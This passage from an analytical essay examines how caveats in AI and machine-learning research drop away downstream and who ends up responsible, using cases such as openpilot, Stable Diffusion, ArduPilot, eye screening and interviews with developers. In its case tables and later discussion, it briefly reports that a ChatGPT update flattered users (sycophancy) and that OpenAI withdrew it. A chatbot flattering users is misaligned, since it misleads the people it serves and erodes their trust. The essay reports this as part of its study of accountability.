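| Image and voice generators | Checks of the data, safety in products | READMEs, model cards, announcements | Outside auditors, then the developers | Illegal images and misuse after release |
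| Eye screening | Use in clinics | The end of the 2016 paper | Google and its partner hospitals | A market, device rules, a national programme |
| Flattery in chatbots | A release test for sycophancy | Nowhere in public | OpenAI | Its own failed update |

The last column contains almost no scope statements. People usually did the missing work because they had a product to sell, a regulator to satisfy or a harm to repair. Google in the Thai clinics and Neuromeka on its production line both had a product in mind, and did much of this work before wide use. LAION cleaned its dataset and OpenAI added a sycophancy test only after something had gone wrong.

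The cases also differ in how much control the developers kept. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it could restore the old model in about a day. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice after 11 days, but users already had copies. ArduPilot's developers have never been able to stop anyone from using it.

The ten cases are not a random sample. Most have a public record because something went wrong or a researcher decided to count, so we can't use the table to estimate how often somebody does the work that authors leave out.

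### Caveats that drop away

Sociologists of science were studying what happens to scientists' caveats long before machine learning conferences asked for them. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar based *Laboratory Life* (1979) on Latour's two years of observation at the Salk Institute, a biology laboratory in California. They sorted scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody states them. Statements in between carry qualifying phrases, which Latour and Woolgar call modalities, about who reported the result or how good the evidence is. As other scientists use a claim, they drop these phrases, and the claim comes to look like fact. Critics can reverse this by adding qualifications.

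The invented robot paper's result could lose its qualifications in the same way. The paper reports that a policy lifted parts in 35 of 40 trials on one arm, with a table in place of the person. A second paper might cite it as showing that the policy "can hand over parts", and a third might cite it only for "robot handover".

Stable Diffusion fits this account well. Its model card still includes LAION's advice against use in finished products, but Stability AI left that advice out when it announced the public release. Developers on Hugging Face similarly dropped restrictive licence clauses in about a third of the steps from a model to an application. Copying makes caveats easier to lose than in biology, because a programmer may download a model without ever seeing the caveat, whereas a biologist who repeats a claim has to leave it out.

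openpilot fits badly. The research notice is still in the README, and people commute with the software anyway. DeepInfra likewise repeats the words "research purposes only" on the page where it sells access to a model. In both cases the caveat survived and changed little. Latour and Woolgar were explaining how people come to believe a claim, and a user can believe every word of a scope statement and still ignore it.

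A caveat may also disappear because it no longer applies. After the prospective study in Thailand, nobody needed to add that Google's eye software had been tested only on stored photographs.

### Who is most certain

MacKenzie (1990), in *Inventing Accuracy*, studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how much judgement had gone into them. People committed to the missile programme who had not produced the figures trusted them most. Opponents and supporters of rival weapons trusted them least. Uncertainty therefore starts fairly high, dips and then rises again with distance from the work, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

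The GPT-4o update looks like an example, because some staff who tested it by hand had doubts and the managers released it anyway. openpilot may be another. Its developers call it alpha-quality software, its customers trust it at motorway speed, and the regulator has doubts. But nobody has asked the customers how certain they are, and comma describes openpilot much more confidently in its advertising than in its README.

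But in the eye screening case, nurses in the Thai clinics, who only used the software, saw its practical failings sooner than the people who had built it. Lahsen raised a similar objection in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), after observing and interviewing climate modellers. Some users were better than the modellers at spotting the models' flaws, and it was often hard to tell producers from users.

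MacKenzie's idea would be easy to test in machine learning. Researchers could ask a method's creators, the developers who build on it and the customers who buy the product to estimate how often the method fails in a given setting, then measure the actual failure rate. None of the ten cases includes such a comparison.

### A boundary around responsibility

The certainty trough is about honest misjudgement, while *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines what scientists gain from how they describe their work. Boundary-work is Gieryn's term for attributing chosen characteristics to science to separate it from something else. For instance, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed useful facts when comparing science with religion and abstract theory when comparing it with engineering.

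Gieryn's closest example to a machine learning paper is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons using published American research, and the Department of Defense had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics meeting. The panel answered that universities produce basic knowledge rather than recipes for hardware, and that the leaks came mostly from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. It therefore opposed restrictions on most university research. The same panel argued that basic research was essential to technological progress, and hinted that the government was spending too little on it.

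Gieryn notes that these positions don't contradict each other, because basic knowledge can eventually lead to weapons. Gieryn was interested in when the panel took each position. When scientists might be blamed, the panel drew a clear line between producing knowledge and using it, to give them "immunity from blame for undesirable consequences" when other people used the research. It blurred the line when scientists wanted money.

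This suggests that we can tell boundary-work from an ordinary scope statement by checking whether the same people claim credit for the use they disclaim. Comma disclaims a use in its README and claims credit for it in its advertising. Stable Diffusion's developers called the weights research artifacts while Stability AI invited the public to try an image-generation application.

Gieryn's account does little to explain the eye screening case. Gulshan and colleagues wrote that further research was necessary, which could have been a polite way to leave the clinical work to others, but Google went into the clinics itself. It is less clear how well the account fits ArduPilot. The project's developers distance themselves from weapons, as the account would lead us to expect, but they also give up work to keep their pledge.

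A scope statement can also be both convenient and true. Kim and colleagues avoided a lot of work by leaving out formal certification, and they accurately said that their paper did not include it.

### Too many hands

Gieryn's scientists shift blame across a boundary, but responsibility can also get lost when nobody is trying to avoid it. Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, a difficulty called the "problem of many hands".

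In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that individuals are responsible more often than they admit. Under the usual test, a person is responsible if their action or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects common excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is also a poor excuse if a competent person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even without foreseeing the particular mistake.

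The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in a 1996 essay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits that essay for machine learning. The essay names four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. The disclaimers in openpilot's README are a clear attempt at the last of these.

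The fatal crash in Louisiana fits the theory. Comma wrote the original software, other developers modified it, a carmaker supplied the brakes, and a driver was supposed to be watching. Stable Diffusion has a similar chain, from the dataset to the method, the trained model and the apps. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how such chains produce a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another and poor records make it hard to tell who could repair the damage.

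The attack on the Russian bombers is a poor fit. Many volunteers wrote ArduPilot, but it was always clear that Ukraine's security service planned the attack. People disagree instead about whether the attack was wrong and what, if anything, the programmers owed to anyone.

Many hands can also stop useful work from happening. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish funders, uses the idea to ask who should put clinical research into practice, and warns that if everyone shares the responsibility, perhaps no one will take it on. Much the same may happen to the limitations that language-processing papers leave for "future work."

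### The portability trap

Programmers have a further reason to leave the setting out. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that computer scientists learn from the start to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning makes this easy because researchers classify problems by the type of task. An algorithm for sorting cases into two groups can predict which defendants will reoffend, which borrowers will default or which employees will do badly, without any change to the code.

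The "portability trap" is the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may be inaccurate or harmful in another. Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness research, where authors often offer one mathematical definition of fairness for every use. They warn that even two courts may have such different concerns that a system designed for one is unsuitable for the other.

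They add that the usual transfer methods don't solve this, because these methods represent a new setting only as a change in the statistical relationship between inputs and correct answers. Adjusting for that change would not have revealed that some nurses in the Thai clinics were advising patients not to take part.

Selbst and colleagues describe a related mistake, the "framing trap", in which designers leave out part of the system that determines the result. Suppose a program rates how likely defendants are to miss their trial, and its designers guarantee that the ratings treat racial groups alike. If judges follow the ratings only sometimes, or ignore them more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds for the judges' decisions. A robot's success rate has the same weakness if a student kept stepping in during testing.

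A designer who avoids the portability trap by building one court's habits into a system ends up with something other courts can't use, and conferences tend to reward general methods. The trap doesn't apply to all safety work, though. When LAION removed links to known abuse images, it helped everyone who later used the cleaned dataset, whatever they used it for.

### What researchers and developers say

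Two interview studies come closer to showing how people make these choices. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities, half of them doctoral students or postdocs and half professors. All did applied work that could lead to public systems, and nine had released one.

All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced some themselves. None looked for them proactively as part of their research. They thought about consequences when a form or a grant application required it, when a colleague happened to bring them up, or after something had gone wrong. Ten admitted they did not spend enough time thinking about consequences, and four spent none.

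The interviewees mainly blamed the lack of any method and the pressure to publish. They also had reasons for thinking their own projects were safe, and some trusted their own good intentions. One doubted that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would choose their model, which is close to the excuse that Thompson rejects. The same researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for a US intelligence agency to spy on people, and said this was more or less why the agency had funded it.

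Several researchers relied on their university's ethics board, although such boards do not consider effects on society. Students counted on their advisers to notice problems, while some professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students. The problem of many hands can therefore arise even between one student and one adviser in the same laboratory.

Experience did change behaviour. Of the 18 who had seen unintended consequences, 13 described how these affected a later decision, such as dropping a project or bringing in an expert. But two researchers who discovered harmful effects after publication could not add a warning to the paper, because they would have had to retract it or contribute substantial new work.

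Do and colleagues chose their interviewees deliberately, and all came from well-funded universities in one region. Even if the sample had been random, finding that none of 20 people planned ahead would be compatible with up to about 14% of researchers doing so (a one-sided 95% bound). People may also exaggerate their concern when an interviewer asks about ethics, so the interviewees' unanimous support is less convincing than their admissions of doing little.

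For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI developers from eight companies (small startups to multinationals), three universities and six open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with that harm was somebody else's job, usually at another point in the supply chain.

People who worked on general tools saw no connection between their work and any particular harm. One compared his work to making machines that make pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. He said he did not know how to prevent harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation knew that the output could be biased. He expected the next engineer to know it too, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

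The developers believed that control increases towards the end of the chain, where the use is more specific. But Widder and Nafus found that people there also passed responsibility on. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Others said that knowing each customer would become impossible as the company grew.

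There were exceptions. One team had a project to track garment workers but let it stall after a member watched the training videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night. A group that made body scanners scanned themselves and talked about how it felt. In both cases the developers had seen the people affected or put themselves in their place.

The sample is again small and not random. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through people they already knew, and all but one of the 27 identified as men. People may also describe their work in interviews differently from how they do it. Still, the two studies used different samples, and both found people who recognised harm and expected somebody else to handle it.

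### The case for dividing the labour

These people were not necessarily wrong to expect others to do the safety work. Programmers divide large systems into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus, who criticise the effects of this habit, cite studies suggesting that modular software may need less repair and be easier to repair, though the evidence is mixed. A robotics researcher who had to learn machine guarding would publish fewer methods and probably design poor guards, while an integrator can design better ones for less money.

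Researchers who develop general methods are also bad at predicting how people will use them. One language researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed found it extremely difficult to say what could go wrong without seeing a system in the real world. That researcher's team had expected hardly anyone to try its demonstration, but people sent it more than a million hostile inputs. The people who deploy a system know things that no author could, such as how long an upload takes in a rural Thai clinic. Selbst and colleagues meant their argument as a criticism of the field, but it also supports this defence, because if so much depends on the setting, an author who has never seen it cannot do the final check.

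The argument that researchers can't reliably foresee how their work will be used is weaker when the use is obvious. Thompson's standard requires only that they knew a kind of harm was likely, so researchers who publish a method for tracking pedestrians need not have known which police force would adopt it.

Even where authors really are the wrong people, leaving a step to others only makes sense if the others take it. Suppose that the step would cost the authors $c_a$ and the deployer $c_d$, that the expected harm if nobody takes it is $H$, and that the deployer takes it with probability $q$. If the authors are less efficient than the deployer but the step is still worth its cost to them ($c_d < c_a < H$), then leaving it to the deployer is cheaper overall when

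$$q\,c_d + (1-q)\,H < c_a, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{H - c_a}{H - c_d}$$

Suppose a safety step would take the authors 5 units of effort and the deployer 1. If skipping it would do harm equivalent to 10 units, the authors can leave it to a deployer who is at least 56% likely to act. If the harm would be 100 units, the deployer has to be at least 96% likely to act. So for serious harms, the deployer's reliability matters much more than its greater efficiency.

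The formula assumes a single deployer. If hundreds of groups use the same dataset, each would have to repeat a check that the dataset's creators could have made once, which favours checking early. But internet connections have to be checked in every clinic anyway.

### Where somebody downstream can act, and must

Deployers are likely to act only if they have the knowledge and the money to do so, and a duty that somebody will enforce. The entries below are judgements based on the ten cases:

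| Who would have to act | Knowledge | Money | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and health services that screen eyes | Yes | Yes | Device rules |
| Integrators of factory robots | In part | Usually | Safety standards, where law or contracts require them |
| Comma, for openpilot | Yes | Some | Road safety law, in part |
| Armed forces that use ArduPilot | Yes | Yes | The law of war, with little outside scrutiny |
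| Companies that use vision methods on people | Yes | Usually | Depends on the country |
| Makers of apps for image generation | In part | Varies | Mostly licence terms |
| OpenAI, for flattery in ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Mainly its own rules |
| Readers of future-work and impact statements | Sometimes | Varies | None |

Eye screening meets the condition best, but even there many patients with a correct referral may never reach a specialist. Factory robots come fairly close, because integration is a recognised profession with its own standard. But integrators can't build on what a laboratory learned if the paper leaves out the emergency stops. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, describes this as one of three ways users end up responsible for risks they don't know about: a supplier may keep the knowledge to itself, may not have noticed the risk, or may supply a part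 that becomes dangerous only in combination with others. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the user still primarily responsible.

In most of the other rows, the duty to do the safety work is weak or missing. OpenAI had the knowledge and money to test for sycophancy, but no one had to run the test. The hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model were in the same position. For image generators, the licence passes the duty to the people who use the model next, and they may ignore it.

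Thompson proposes naming in advance the people who must watch for defects in how an organisation works and get them changed, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. These overseers have to be both independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson admits that the two requirements conflict, because insiders have the best knowledge. This difficulty has already arisen in eye screening. Google and its partner hospital could regrade thousands of photographs because they had the images, but they were checking their own product. The team that worked with Britain's health service was more independent of the manufacturers, but its comparison included only eight of the 32 algorithms it considered.
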